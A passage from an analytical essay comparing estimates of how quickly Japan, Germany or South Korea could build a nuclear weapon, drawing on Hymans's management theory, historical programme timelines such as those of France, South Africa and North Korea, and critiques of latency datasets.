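Henke's work shows that the two views can fit together. She thinks a determined Germany could still produce a small arsenal. The Hertie School, the Berlin university where she teaches, also lists the lasting constraints she sees, including closed civil nuclear infrastructure, strong public opposition and treaty commitments. People who quote only one of these judgements will put Germany either close to a bomb or years away from one.

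The multi-year estimates are better grounded in one respect. The American estimate of 1967 and the Japanese study of 2006 were government attempts to work out the time and cost of a whole programme, while Hecker and Grossi were answering interviewers. However, the official figures are old, and both concern Japan. For Germany, the several-years view rests on a qualified description of the country as a threshold state and on Moormann's judgement, which is not much firmer than Grossi's "matter of months". The case is strongest for South Korea, because even Hecker, who gives short estimates for Japan, thinks South Korea would need years.

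## The view that management and politics set the pace

Analysts who think Japan or Germany could build a bomb within months and those who think it would take years both reason from what the country already has. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, reasons instead from how earlier weapons programmes went. He accepts that the bomb may have become technically easier to build. If technical difficulty set the pace, later programmes should have been faster, but they were slower and more of them failed.

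He counts seventeen dedicated projects, cases in which a state decided to pursue the bomb rather than merely explore the idea. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten begun since then, three succeeded, taking about seventeen years on average. Six ended without a bomb, and Iran's was unresolved when he wrote.

| State | Start | Outcome | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
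| United States | 1942 | Bomb | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | Bomb | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | Bomb | 6 |
| France | 1954 | Bomb | 6 |
| China | 1955 | Bomb | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | Bomb | 15 |
| India | 1964 | Bomb | 10 |
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Bomb | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Bomb | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
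| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Bomb | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Unresolved in 2012 | 26 |
| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

Hymans argues against a belief he finds throughout the literature. He quotes Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear establishment, who wrote in 2009 that any well-industrialised society with enough money, talent and determination could have the bomb in less than three years. They named Germany, Taiwan and Brazil, and thought Japan could be quicker because it already had the plants. The record is good evidence that most states could not build a bomb that quickly, but it is weaker evidence about Germany and Japan, because none of the ten later projects was run by a rich industrial democracy.

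### How the cases are counted

Hymans took his list from a dataset by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and made four changes. He removed Argentina, because his own research had convinced him that it never had a weapons project. He moved Yugoslavia from "exploring" the bomb to "pursuing" it, because President Tito ordered a project in 1974. He added Syria, whose programme came to light only in 2007. He dated North Korea's success to 2009, because he considers its 2006 test a failure. He calls the data "hardly unimpeachable", but says that the other available lists show the same trends.

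The changes don't create the trend. Two of them add a failure and one removes one, and North Korea would have taken more than 25 years even with the earlier date.

Hymans's inconsistent end points are a bigger problem. He normally counts the years to a first successful test. For Israel and Pakistan, as he explains in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he counts to when they allegedly had working but untested weapons. For India he counts to the 1974 test of what the government called a peaceful device, although according to Levite and Dalton a stockpile came much later. By the standard he used for Pakistan, India might have needed far more than ten years, and the early projects would look slower.

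The starting points are debatable too. Hymans gives China nine years, while *You Can’t Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, gives it about five. Britain's six years begin in 1946, after the British had taken part in the American wartime project. Different starting points could change both averages by some years, but they would not explain why all seven early projects succeeded and six of the later ones produced no weapon.

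The seventeen-year average also comes from only three successes, which took five, eighteen and twenty-nine years. South Africa's project, at five years, took less time than five of the seven early projects. That spread is more informative than the average about how long a capable state needs.

Hymans also checked whether earlier civil nuclear work explains the differences. The first three states had almost no such experience and finished quickly, while most of the later ones had run a research reactor for years before they started. Only India, he says, already had separated fissile material when it began, and it took ten years. India in the 1960s is an imperfect guide to Japan today, but its experience suggests that a state with the material is not necessarily close to a weapon.

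### Scientists and their leaders

A weapons programme needs large numbers of highly trained staff to cooperate and work carefully for years. Hymans thinks they do so when leaders respect their professional judgement. In his account, they also need ample resources, control over their own work and an emotional commitment to the project, which usually comes from national pride.

Whether leaders show this respect depends largely on the kind of state they run, which Hymans describes using two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, strong institutions keep politicians out of technical decisions, and a leader who tries to meddle faces consequences. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one dominant ruler faces few such barriers, and officials expect him to interfere. They learn to avoid attention, technical questions become political, and the project suffers from delay, corruption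 and blame-shifting. Hymans adds that the more such a ruler wants the bomb, the more likely he is to interfere.

Iraq is his main example. *Botching the Bomb* (2012), his shorter version of the argument for *Foreign Affairs*, describes how Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme in the 1980s and bullied its staff. In 1987 Kamel asked a team leader, Mahdi Obeidi, how long one task would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel told him to do it in 45 days. The rushed work failed at its first trial. After ten years and a billion dollars, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade material. A foreign spy who obtained Obeidi's schedule would not have learned how long he really expected the work to take.

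Poverty does not seem to be the main cause of failure. Hymans finds that the states that failed had a considerably higher average income per head when they started their programs than the states that succeeded.

China looks like an exception, since Mao's state was hardly legal-rational, yet it tested a device three years ahead of its original target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project, put expertise ahead of political loyalty, and liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." Hymans thinks that if Nie had been merely competent, the project would have been unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began, and China would probably still have had no bomb a decade later.

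Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also blames Iraq's institutions, but for a different reason. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Braut-Hegghammer, who used documents and interviews for her book on Iraq and Libya, writes that scientists mostly ran these programmes without interference from the leader. They passed on only selected information, so neither ruler had a clear picture of the work. Her *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* says that Iraq came "dangerously close" to a breakthrough before the 1991 ceasefire, whereas Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within. The disagreement matters a great deal for judging Iraq, but less for Japan or Germany, where institutions are strong enough to avoid both interference by leaders and poor oversight.

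### What the reviewers disputed

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. The reviewers admired the book and agreed that weapons projects had become less efficient, but they doubted mostly whether he had shown the cause.

Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the type of state often does not predict the quality of management. The Soviet Union was neopatrimonial and ran the second most efficient project in history. The United States ran the most efficient one, but scores below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans uses. Hymans replies that institutions "are not destiny", that states lie along a spectrum, and that exceptional people such as Nie can offset a bad system. He also says he gives little weight to the index, which he calls very crude.

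The reply is reasonable as history, but it makes the theory less useful for forecasting. If a gifted general can rescue a programme in a badly run state, an outsider has to know who is in charge before estimating how long the work will take.

Gaurav Kampani objects that, on his reading of Hymans's own evidence, Saddam left his scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. Kampani blames the chief scientist's authoritarian habits, a shortage of skilled people and Iraq's weak industry. He also asks why the same state succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons. Hymans answers that Saddam always kept his scientists under tight control and that Kamel only made it tighter. He welcomes comparing different technologies, but does not explain why Iraq's other programmes did better.

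If Kampani is right about industry, the short estimates for Japan and Germany gain some support, because both countries are heavily industrialized. Hymans's evidence can't settle the question, because the well-managed states he studies were often also the better-equipped ones, and China is his only clear example of good management in a poor country.

The small number of cases makes it hard to separate one cause from another. Hymans examined four countries in depth, and Kampani thinks that two of them, Yugoslavia and Argentina, have little to do with the main theory. Yugoslavia's problem was that its scientists emigrated. In Argentina, Juan Perón trusted a physicist who turned out to be a fraud, on a project that is not among the seventeen. Fuhrmann concludes that the case studies may persuade readers that management matters, but don't show how much it matters compared with other causes. Similarly,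 Hibbs thinks the book illustrates that good management matters, but he separates that claim from its far more ambitious theory of efficiency. Hymans agrees that researchers should measure how much each cause matters, but says that scholars had not yet developed the rival explanations enough for him to test them.

Fuhrmann suggests that the pace depends on how much leaders want a weapon. The United States built the bomb while fighting the largest war in history, while Brazil's need for one faded as its surroundings became safer. Hymans replies that he deliberately studied only states that had committed themselves to building a weapon, so that differences in will would matter less. His best counterexample is France, which tested a device in February 1960 even though several prime ministers had tried to undo Pierre Mendès France's December 1954 decision to pursue one.

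### Pressure from outside

The NPT is an obvious alternative explanation for the slowdown, because it came into force in 1970, the year Hymans uses as his dividing line. He accepts that the treaty closed off the most straightforward routes to a bomb, but says it became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. That was when governments expanded export controls and began to enforce them seriously, and inspectors became more thorough.

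He is equally sceptical about force. He argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned Saddam's vague intentions into a dedicated project and rallied the scientists behind it. Sabotage came too late to explain the trend, because the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian equipment in 2010, when Iran's project was already twenty-five years old by his dates.

These replies deal more with whether outsiders could obstruct the work than with whether their pressure could persuade a government to stop. Hymans counts every abandoned project as a failure, whatever the reason. South Korea gave up under American pressure after eight years, which does not prove that its scientists could not have finished. Brazil's case is similar if Fuhrmann is right about it. Hymans answers that, apart from Iraq, none of the six states that failed had made much progress by the time it gave up, even those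 that had worked for eight or twelve years.

Foreign pressure can also work through a country's domestic politics, so the two are harder to treat as rival explanations. According to the Arms Control Association's review of *Seeking the Bomb*, by the political scientist Vipin Narang, the 2015 nuclear deal both delayed Iran's programme and deepened divisions among Iranians over whether to acquire a weapon.

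### Decisions to speed up, slow down or stop

Lisa Langdon Koch's *Nuclear Decisions* (2023) explains more fully why commitment wavers. Koch treats a weapons programme as a series of decisions by leaders to accelerate or reverse the work, rather than one decision followed by a rush to build. She thinks these choices largely determine whether a state ends up with a bomb.

She identifies two influences on the leaders. The first is domestic. According to the Keck Center at Claremont McKenna College, where she teaches, experts in scientific and military organisations can shape what a leader believes about the benefits and drawbacks. The second is the international system, which she divides into three eras (1941 to 1964, 1965 to 1974 and 1975 to the present), each with tighter constraints than the last.

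Koch's last era begins about fifteen years before the controls that Hymans thinks were the first to have real force. Both can be right, because Hymans asks whether inspectors and export controls could stop the work, while Koch asks how leaders weigh the consequences of continuing. But if Koch is right, some of the extra years after 1970 came from leaders choosing to go slowly, and bad management does not explain all of them.

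Her approach also makes it harder to date the start of a weapons program. She identifies a Soviet decision to accelerate in 1942, three years before Hymans's start date for the Soviet program. Her theory depends on what advisers told leaders in private, and her nine cases include the Soviet Union and Israel, where outsiders can't easily check that advice.

Koch's argument is a problem for the usual breakout estimate, which assumes full backing from the day of the decision. A Japanese programme that took three to five years would probably outlast the cabinet that ordered it. Each new prime minister would have to decide whether to continue, with new advice from the armed forces and scientists and warnings from abroad. A six-month programme would mostly avoid this problem, which may be part of why the six-month estimate appeals to politicians.

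### Quick once decided, slow to decide

Hymans's theory implies that a well-run democracy with a strong civil nuclear sector could build a bomb fairly fast, as reviewer Michael Chase concludes in the 2013 roundtable. Chase names South Korea and Japan among the allies "most likely to succeed", perhaps relatively quickly, if they ever launched a project. Hymans heartily endorses Chase's comments, but neither gives a figure for how long a project would take.

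Hymans expects the delay to come before a government decides to build a weapon. In *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011), an article about Japan, he counts the people and institutions that must agree before a government can change nuclear policy radically. He argues that the more of these "veto players" a country has, the less likely it is to choose the bomb. Their number in Japan has grown since the 1950s, and he considers the country's traditional policy "next to impossible to change quickly or quietly". Japan would need a long public debate before building a bomb, and foreign governments could also take part in it.

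A summary of his argument from Harvard's Belfer Center contrasts Japan with India. In India, the prime minister has direct authority over nuclear policy, and in 1998 the newly elected Atal Bihari Vajpayee could decide alone and in secret to add nuclear weapons to the arsenal. A Japanese prime minister would need the agreement of several others, including the economy ministry, which sets energy strategy and controls licensing.

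Hymans reads Japan's plutonium differently from Sneider. He raises the possibility that what looks like deliberate hedging is left over from old choices that nobody now has the power to reverse. He thinks a state with a large stock of fissile material and many veto players is probably less likely to end up with a bomb than a state with a small nuclear sector and few veto players.

The same article also gives reason to doubt that a programme would move quickly after the decision. The fast democratic projects of the 1940s and 1950s did not face today's checks. American officials kept the nature of the wartime project largely hidden from Congress until after Hiroshima, and most other countries copied that secretive, top-down model. Hymans says that environmental movements and privatisation have since broken it up in most advanced industrial countries. None of his seventeen projects took place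 in a rich democracy with modern checks on nuclear policy, so his early cases may understate how long such a country would take. A ministry or court that could block the decision could probably also slow the programme.

The scientists might not cooperate either. Hymans's theory depends on staff wanting to build the bomb, and he writes in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that leaders whose staff do not want to will have to wait a very long time. Thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers moved to the West, and Ivan Supek, a prominent physicist who stayed in touch with Western colleagues, campaigned against nuclear weapons. In Japan or Germany, an invasion nearby or the loss of American protection might inspire the patriotism that Hymans thinks drove the early projects. If an unpopular government gave the order in calmer times, scientists might resign instead, and no published estimate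 for either country seems to allow for that.

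## How long earlier programmes took

The only direct evidence of how long a bomb takes comes from governments that tried to build one. Hymans summarises that evidence in two averages, which do not show how uncertain the dates are or why some programmes ended. The table below covers India and the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed. The decision years come from Hymans's list, except for France, where the exact day comes from an official history by CEA/DAM (2025). CEA/DAM is the military division of the French atomic energy commission and built the French bomb. The test dates are public record.

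| State | Political decision | First test | Elapsed time | Source for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 16 July 1945 | About 3 years | Hymans |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 29 August 1949 | About 4 years | Hymans |
| Britain | 1946 | 3 October 1952 | About 6 years | Hymans |
| France | 26 December 1954 | 13 February 1960 | Just over 5 years | CEA/DAM |
| China | 1955 | 16 October 1964 | About 9 years | Hymans |
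| India | 1964 | 18 May 1974 | About 10 years | Hymans |

Wealth explains the two ends of this table better than the middle. The United States was the richest of the six and the fastest, while China and India were the poorest and the slowest. But the Soviet Union finished in four years after a war that wrecked much of its industry, and Britain took six despite its part in the American wartime project. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, Sagan cites research by Itty Abraham showing that every nuclear-armed state has had some outside help. Even the Americans and the Soviets drew on German scientists, colleagues from allied countries or spies in other states' programmes.

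The table cannot show how much a civil nuclear sector helps, because none of the six states had a large one when its weapons programme began. It also stops at the first test, which not everyone accepts as the end point. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) counts a state as possessing nuclear weapons only if it has a device it can deliver. By that rule, France did not yet possess nuclear weapons on the day of its first test, because CEA/DAM still had to turn the device into something an aircraft could carry.

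### France: five years or 22 months

French leaders kept open the option of building a bomb long before anyone decided to build one. The ordinance that created the atomic energy commission (CEA) in October 1945 listed national defence among the commission's purposes. In April 1950 the government dismissed the CEA's scientific head, Frédéric Joliot, because of his ties to the Communist Party and his hostility to a French bomb. In July 1952 parliament voted for a five-year atomic energy plan worth 38 billion francs. The plan had no declared military aim, but Communist deputies saw that it could lead to a bomb and proposed an amendment banning French nuclear weapons, which a large majority rejected.

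On 26 December 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France met ministers and senior officials at the foreign ministry. They concluded that France should launch programmes for nuclear weapons and nuclear-powered submarines, that the weapons decision should stay secret, and that the defence minister should put a draft decision to the cabinet. Three days later the government set up an office inside the CEA, the Bureau d'Études Générales (General Studies Bureau), to produce a first device. Mendès France lost office in February 1955, before his government had taken any formal decision.

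In May 1955, when France still had no public policy of building a bomb, ministers under Edgar Faure signed an agreement that committed 20 billion francs from the defence budget. A secret decree on the same day set up a military plan worth 100 billion, more than double the 1952 energy plan. Guy Mollet, who became prime minister in 1956, at first opposed a French bomb, but his defence minister, Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, helped change his mind that year. On 11 April 1958 Félix Gaillard, by then prime minister, ordered the CEA and the armed forces to be ready for a first series of tests from the first quarter of 1960. Charles de Gaulle confirmed the order on 22 July 1958, and France carried out its first test on 13 February 1960.

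The length of the French programme depends on the starting point chosen. It took more than seven and a half years from the 1952 energy plan, just over five years from the December 1954 meeting, 22 months from Gaillard's order, and less than 19 months from de Gaulle's confirmation.

The 22-month figure is the most misleading of them, because work was already under way when Gaillard gave his order. The bureau had existed for more than three years, and he was setting a date for the result. He could name a quarter almost two years ahead, and the programme could meet it, presumably because the CEA already knew how much work remained.

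The 1954 date has problems too, since the meeting led to no formal decision. Hymans treats it as a decision that later prime ministers tried to undo. CEA/DAM describes a more gradual process in which each government added money or an agreement to what its predecessor had left. As the successor to the secret bureau, CEA/DAM has some reason to present the programme as steady. But the historian Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France (1945-1958)*, also finds that France was interested in the bomb before de Gaulle's Fifth Republic. He thinks that rivalry with allies drove the choice more than fear of an enemy, and that the decision became clearer after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure made France and Britain give up a military operation in Egypt. That would support yet another starting date.

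It is hard to say which French duration is the better guide to Japan. Counting from 1954 includes years of industrial construction that Japan could skip, because it already has the kind of nuclear industry that France spent the 1950s building. But by the time of the 1958 order, France also had a weapons bureau, a military budget and a test site, and Japan has none of these as far as anyone outside its government knows. People who give short estimates for Japan are in effect assuming that it could start from France's 1958 position without the work France did over the previous four years.

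### Four programmes that ended

Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all did some work towards a weapon but stopped before they had one. South Africa built weapons and then gave them up. In *Swords from Plowshares* (1977), a team led by the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter estimated how long each would need to make a first bomb. According to Sagan's review of the study, the estimates were one year for Sweden, Taiwan and South Africa and four years for South Korea.

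Swedish military researchers studied nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1972, or 27 years by the longest count. For most of that time the government avoided a decision. The armed forces wanted the weapon, and the supreme commander called for it publicly in 1954. The governing Social Democrats disagreed among themselves, and in the late 1950s they settled on research that would keep the option open without committing the country to it. Opposition inside the party grew, the cost threatened conventional forces, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Five years after the programme closed, Wohlstetter's team estimated that Sweden was a year away from a bomb. The estimate may have described Swedish industry fairly, but Sweden no longer had any plan to build a weapon.

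Scholars disagree about whether work like Sweden's counts as a weapons programme. Hymans leaves both Sweden and Taiwan out of his seventeen dedicated projects. The two research centres that published Bleek's history of proliferation give different figures for his count of states that launched a programme. The Belfer Center's summary gives seventeen, and the James Martin Center's gives sixteen.

President Park Chung-hee started South Korea's programme in 1970, when the United States was about to withdraw some of its troops. Washington then used the alliance to stop him. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon afterwards gave up a planned purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Hymans dates the project's end to 1978, after eight years, but some accounts put it in 1981, by which time Park was dead and his successor, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted American support. South Korea had already been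 working for seven years when Wohlstetter's team estimated that it was still four years from a bomb.

Taiwan's leaders began work after China's first test in October 1964. The United States made them pull back in the 1970s, but research continued until January 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at the nuclear research institute, defected to the United States with evidence of it. The Reagan administration then pressed Taiwan to close the programme, which had lasted more than 23 years, with interruptions. Taiwan was supposedly a year from a bomb in 1977 but had still not built one eleven years later. The estimate may still have been right, because Taiwan was under heavy American pressure in those years and its leaders may never have ordered a bomb to be built.

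Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, code each state that considered a bomb by the threats it faced, its strength relative to its adversaries and the protection it had from allies. South Korea and Taiwan both faced a dangerous neighbour and relied on the United States alone for protection. Their doubts about that protection gave them a reason to start weapons programmes, and their continued dependence on it gave Washington the means to stop them. Japan and Germany also depend on the United States today, so the South Korean and Taiwanese cases are probably more relevant to them than the faster programmes of the 1940s.

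Of the earlier programmes, South Africa's best supports short estimates. Hymans counts five years, from 1974 to 1979, although some accounts put the first work in the late 1960s. Bell (2021), in *Nuclear Reactions*, a study of how states behave once they have nuclear weapons, also uses 1979 as his reference year for South Africa. If 1979 is right, the 1977 estimate of one year was only about a year too short. South Africa was also a middle-sized economy under growing international isolation. However, it had not joined the NPT, so it was not breaking that treaty and had not accepted inspection of its whole nuclear sector.

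South Africa built six weapons in the 1980s but never openly tested one. It had prepared a test site in 1977, but the Soviet Union discovered it and Western governments pressed South Africa to abandon the test. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and in 1993 de Klerk told parliament what the country had built and dismantled. He said the threat had receded because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Some historians also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to its successors. The programme lasted about fifteen years, from the decision to build weapons to their renunciation.

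### How well outsiders estimated

Wohlstetter's study named countries and gave figures, so readers can compare its estimates with what happened. It put nine states within a year of a bomb: Japan, West Germany, South Africa, Belgium, Taiwan, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada and Sweden. Of these, only South Africa built one. The study gave fifteen others four years, including Pakistan, which needed another thirteen by Hymans's dates. Israel was also on the four-year list, although Hymans believes it already had working weapons by 1973. The study estimated that the remaining states, which had no nuclear infrastructure, would need at least six years. North Korea, which was not on either list, took 29 years.

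The study estimated how long states would need if they tried to build a weapon, so the eight that never built one do not count against it. Pakistan and North Korea are harder to reconcile with its estimates because they did try. Sagan attributes the gap to the study's assumptions. The team based its timelines on American experience, and so assumed that every government would work with American competence and wartime urgency. It also assumed that a government, once it decided to build a weapon, would have broad political support and face no obstruction at home or abroad. Wohlstetter's team did warn that its figures were "rough approximations". Sagan adds that the study helped to bring about the tighter non-proliferation policies that followed, at least in the United States, and so contributed to its own forecasts being wrong.

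In a later study, from 2006, Robert Harney and colleagues estimated that a state starting with little more than raw material would need about six and a half years to produce a small first batch of weapons at a normal pace. A crash programme would save only about a year and a half, bringing the total to just under five years. Sagan thinks these estimates would be too short for many governments, because they assume a well-run organisation, but might also be too long, because they assume American peacetime habits of careful testing.

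Governments' own estimates have also erred in both directions. Levite (2019) asks why so few of the states that outsiders believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them, and his first explanation concerns intelligence estimates and similar analysis rather than the states themselves. Sagan notes the opposite error in Iraq, where the secret programme turned out after the 1991 Gulf War to be much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated, though Hymans thinks it was failing anyway. Overestimating a programme usually does less political damage than missing a real bomb, which may push analysts towards shorter timelines.

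### Counting the states that could

Many claims about breakout time begin with a count of states that are "capable" of building a weapon. Sagan traces one popular figure to a 2004 speech by Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA. ElBaradei said that by some estimates 40 or more countries had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons, and that their intentions would matter greatly if they also had the fissile material. Others soon dropped the condition about fissile material. The Austrian government turned "know-how" into "technical capability". Greenpeace said that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months", and attributed this to ElBaradei. When he warned in 2006 that the world might end up with another 20 or 30 "virtual" nuclear weapon states, several writers reported that these states already existed.

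Academic counts of nuclear-capable states had a similar weakness. In 1984 the political scientist Stephen Meyer listed 34 states that had the latent ability to build nuclear weapons in 1982. He could not directly measure whether a country's engineers were good enough, so he used substitutes, such as whether it had run a research reactor for three years and whether it made or assembled cars. Richard Stoll updated the list to 48 states in 1992, partly by assuming that any country could buy uranium. In an earlier book, Hymans relied on Stoll's figures when he described a "yawning gap" between the number of states that could build the bomb and the number that had done so.

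Sagan objects that these lists hardly measure fissile material, the hardest requirement to meet. For example, a widely used dataset by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke rated Trinidad and Tobago closer to a weapon in 2001 than North Korea, which tested one five years later. It also gave South Africa less than full capability, although South Africa had already built six weapons. Sagan thinks such lists confuse whether a state could eventually run a weapons programme without foreign help, which no state has ever done, with how quickly it could build a weapon from where it stands now. The second question is the one that matters for breakout time.

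Sagan's criticism also has consequences for policy. Jo and Gartzke had concluded that supporters of the NPT were too enthusiastic about it, because nuclear technology was spreading in spite of the treaty. But their proxy for that spread was the number of years since 1938, which rises whatever anyone does. Sagan concludes that the treaty has not produced a world in which dozens of states could build a weapon soon.

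*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) came closer to what Sagan wanted by counting enrichment and reprocessing plants instead of general industry. Its dataset covers 1939 to 2012. Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset* lists 253 of these plants and records when each was built and operated, whether it had foreign help, whether it served military purposes and whether it may have been secret. By this measure, 31 countries had the capacity to build nuclear weapons at some time, and ten of them went on to acquire them.

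The 31 countries are easy to confuse with the 31 states that Bleek says explored a weapons programme, but the matching totals are a coincidence. Fuhrmann and Tkach counted countries by whether they had certain plants, and Bleek counted them by whether their governments showed an interest in weapons.

The dataset is a much better guide than car factories to which countries might have a short breakout time, but it doesn't give the time itself. Fuhrmann has since written in War on the Rocks that a country with enrichment or reprocessing technology has a relatively short timeline, "perhaps just a few months". That is reasonable for a state with a large working plant and people who know what to do next, but much less convincing as a general rule, as India's ten years suggest. Sagan would probably reject any general rule. He points out that pregnancy lasts about nine months for almost everyone,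 whereas two states starting from the same technical level are likely to take different lengths of time to build a weapon.

### Does a civil nuclear sector help?

*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, a 2017 article in *International Security*, found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Such programmes supply some of what a weapons programme needs, but the article attributes its finding to the political obstacles they also create.

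Sagan suggests that managers of a successful nuclear industry have good reason to keep their country in the non-proliferation system, because they depend on foreign finance, suppliers and regulators. Managers of a struggling industry might see a bomb as a way to justify their budgets. He cites Abraham's finding that India's poor record in producing nuclear power encouraged its nuclear laboratories to lobby for weapons. If he is right, Japan and South Korea, with their large commercial industries, have more to lose than India did. Germany has closed its power reactors, so it has less of an industry to protect.

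A strong civil sector might still help a government build a weapon faster once it has decided to. Sagan thinks it could also affect the decision, because advocates of a bomb can argue that building one would be easy, and because a leader who expects to be in office only briefly might hope to finish in time. French prime ministers of the 1950s had no such hope, but the CEA and the defence ministry kept the programme going as governments fell.

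### What carries over to a developed state today

The French and South African cases make it plausible that a capable state could build a first device within about five years of a serious commitment. They are less useful for judging whether Japan could do it in one year. Japan has far more nuclear industry than either country had when it started, which should save time, but nobody has measured how much. The spread of scientific knowledge since the 1950s should also help, though South Korea's seven years without a weapon show that it is not enough by itself.

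Japan and Germany face legal barriers that France did not. France began its programme before the NPT existed. According to CEA/DAM, Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA from 1951 to 1958, fought a planned European defence treaty and an early draft of the Euratom treaty because each would have kept France from building its own bomb. Japan and Germany accepted restrictions of this kind decades ago, so they would have to break or leave a treaty to build a weapon. France could also test in the Sahara, in what was then French territory, and neither Japan nor Germany has anywhere comparable.

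No state with a large civil nuclear sector under full safeguards has openly tried to build a weapon, so all of this evidence is indirect. The closest case is Taiwan, which had signed the NPT and had six power reactors by the mid-1980s while it carried on secret weapons research. Because Washington stopped the work, nobody knows how long Taiwan would have needed to finish, and the case is better evidence of how allies can stop a programme than of how long the engineering takes.

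## From a first bomb to a warhead that fits a missile

A first device only has to explode once, at a site its builders have prepared, whereas a missile warhead has to be small and light enough for the missile to carry, and it has to survive the flight and work reliably. Officials often use "miniaturisation" to cover all these requirements, not just size and weight, which is one reason their judgements are hard to compare.

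### How long other states took

China is the best precedent for a short interval. It held its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964 and tested a missile warhead on 27 October 1966, just over two years later (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026, *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes*). In the 1966 test, China launched a missile with a live warhead and exploded the warhead at the end of the flight.

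Those two years don't measure how long the warhead took, because China's work on the missile and the bomb overlapped. China had successfully flown an earlier version of the missile in June 1964, before it had exploded any nuclear device. Hymans dates the decision to build a bomb to 1955, about eleven years before China had a missile warhead.

Other states took longer after their first test. The Soviet Union tested a device in August 1949 and first exploded a warhead carried by a missile in February 1956, six and a half years later. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), dates the oldest nuclear-capable missile in Pakistan's present force to 2002 and the oldest in India's to 2003. That gives intervals of four and five years, though India's is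 29 years if counted from its first device, which it set off in 1974. Neither country has exploded a warhead carried by a missile, and the year a missile entered service does not prove that a nuclear warhead was ready for it.

### North Korea since 2006

North Korea is the most recent state to go from a first nuclear test to missile warheads, and outsiders have disagreed about its progress at almost every stage. Before that test, some American officials already said it had a missile warhead. In April 2005 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, told senators that North Korea could arm a missile with a nuclear device, but officials then played down the remark.

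North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was the weakest first test by any state. Hymans quotes Jungmin Kang and Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, who thought North Korea had declared itself nuclear-armed and then shown that it was not. After the second test, in 2009, American intelligence said only that the explosion was "probably" nuclear. Hymans thought that even a successful second test would leave open whether North Korea could make reliable, deliverable warheads.

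After its third test, in February 2013, North Korea said it had used a smaller and lighter device. Two months later Congressman Doug Lamborn read out a sentence from a DIA report at a public hearing. The agency had "moderate confidence" that North Korea had nuclear weapons that ballistic missiles could deliver, though it expected their reliability to be low. Within hours the Pentagon's spokesman said it would be inaccurate to suggest that North Korea had fully tested or demonstrated such a capability. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, added that the sentence did not represent the view of the intelligence agencies as a whole.

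American commanders soon moved closer to the DIA's view. In October 2014 General Curtis Scaparrotti, who led American forces in South Korea, said he believed North Korea could miniaturise a device, although he had not seen it test one. In April 2015 Admiral William Gortney, who commanded the defence of North America, said North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a long-range missile.

South Korea's defence ministry was more cautious. Its white paper of January 2015 said North Korean miniaturisation had reached a "considerable level". In March 2016, when North Korean state media showed Kim Jong Un beside what they called a miniaturised warhead, the ministry said it did not believe that North Korea had one. The two statements are compatible only because "considerable level" is vague enough to describe progress short of a miniaturised warhead.

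In August 2017, a month before North Korea's sixth and most recent nuclear test, the *Washington Post* reported a new DIA assessment that the country had produced warheads for its missiles, including intercontinental ones. Three years later, Reuters described a confidential report to the United Nations in which several governments judged that North Korea had "probably" developed devices small enough for its ballistic missiles. But as of January 2026, Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence that it has an operational warhead for an intercontinental missile.

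North Korea had some kind of missile warhead within seven years of its first test, according to the DIA's 2013 judgement. It had one for long-range missiles within eleven years, according to the 2017 assessment, but public evidence has still not proven this after nineteen. Some of this disagreement is about standards of proof. The DIA could draw on secret intelligence, while Kristensen and Korda described what anyone can check, so both may be right. Much of the rest is about range, because a long flight is harder on a warhead than a short one and North Korea has never demonstrated an intercontinental missile with a live warhead.

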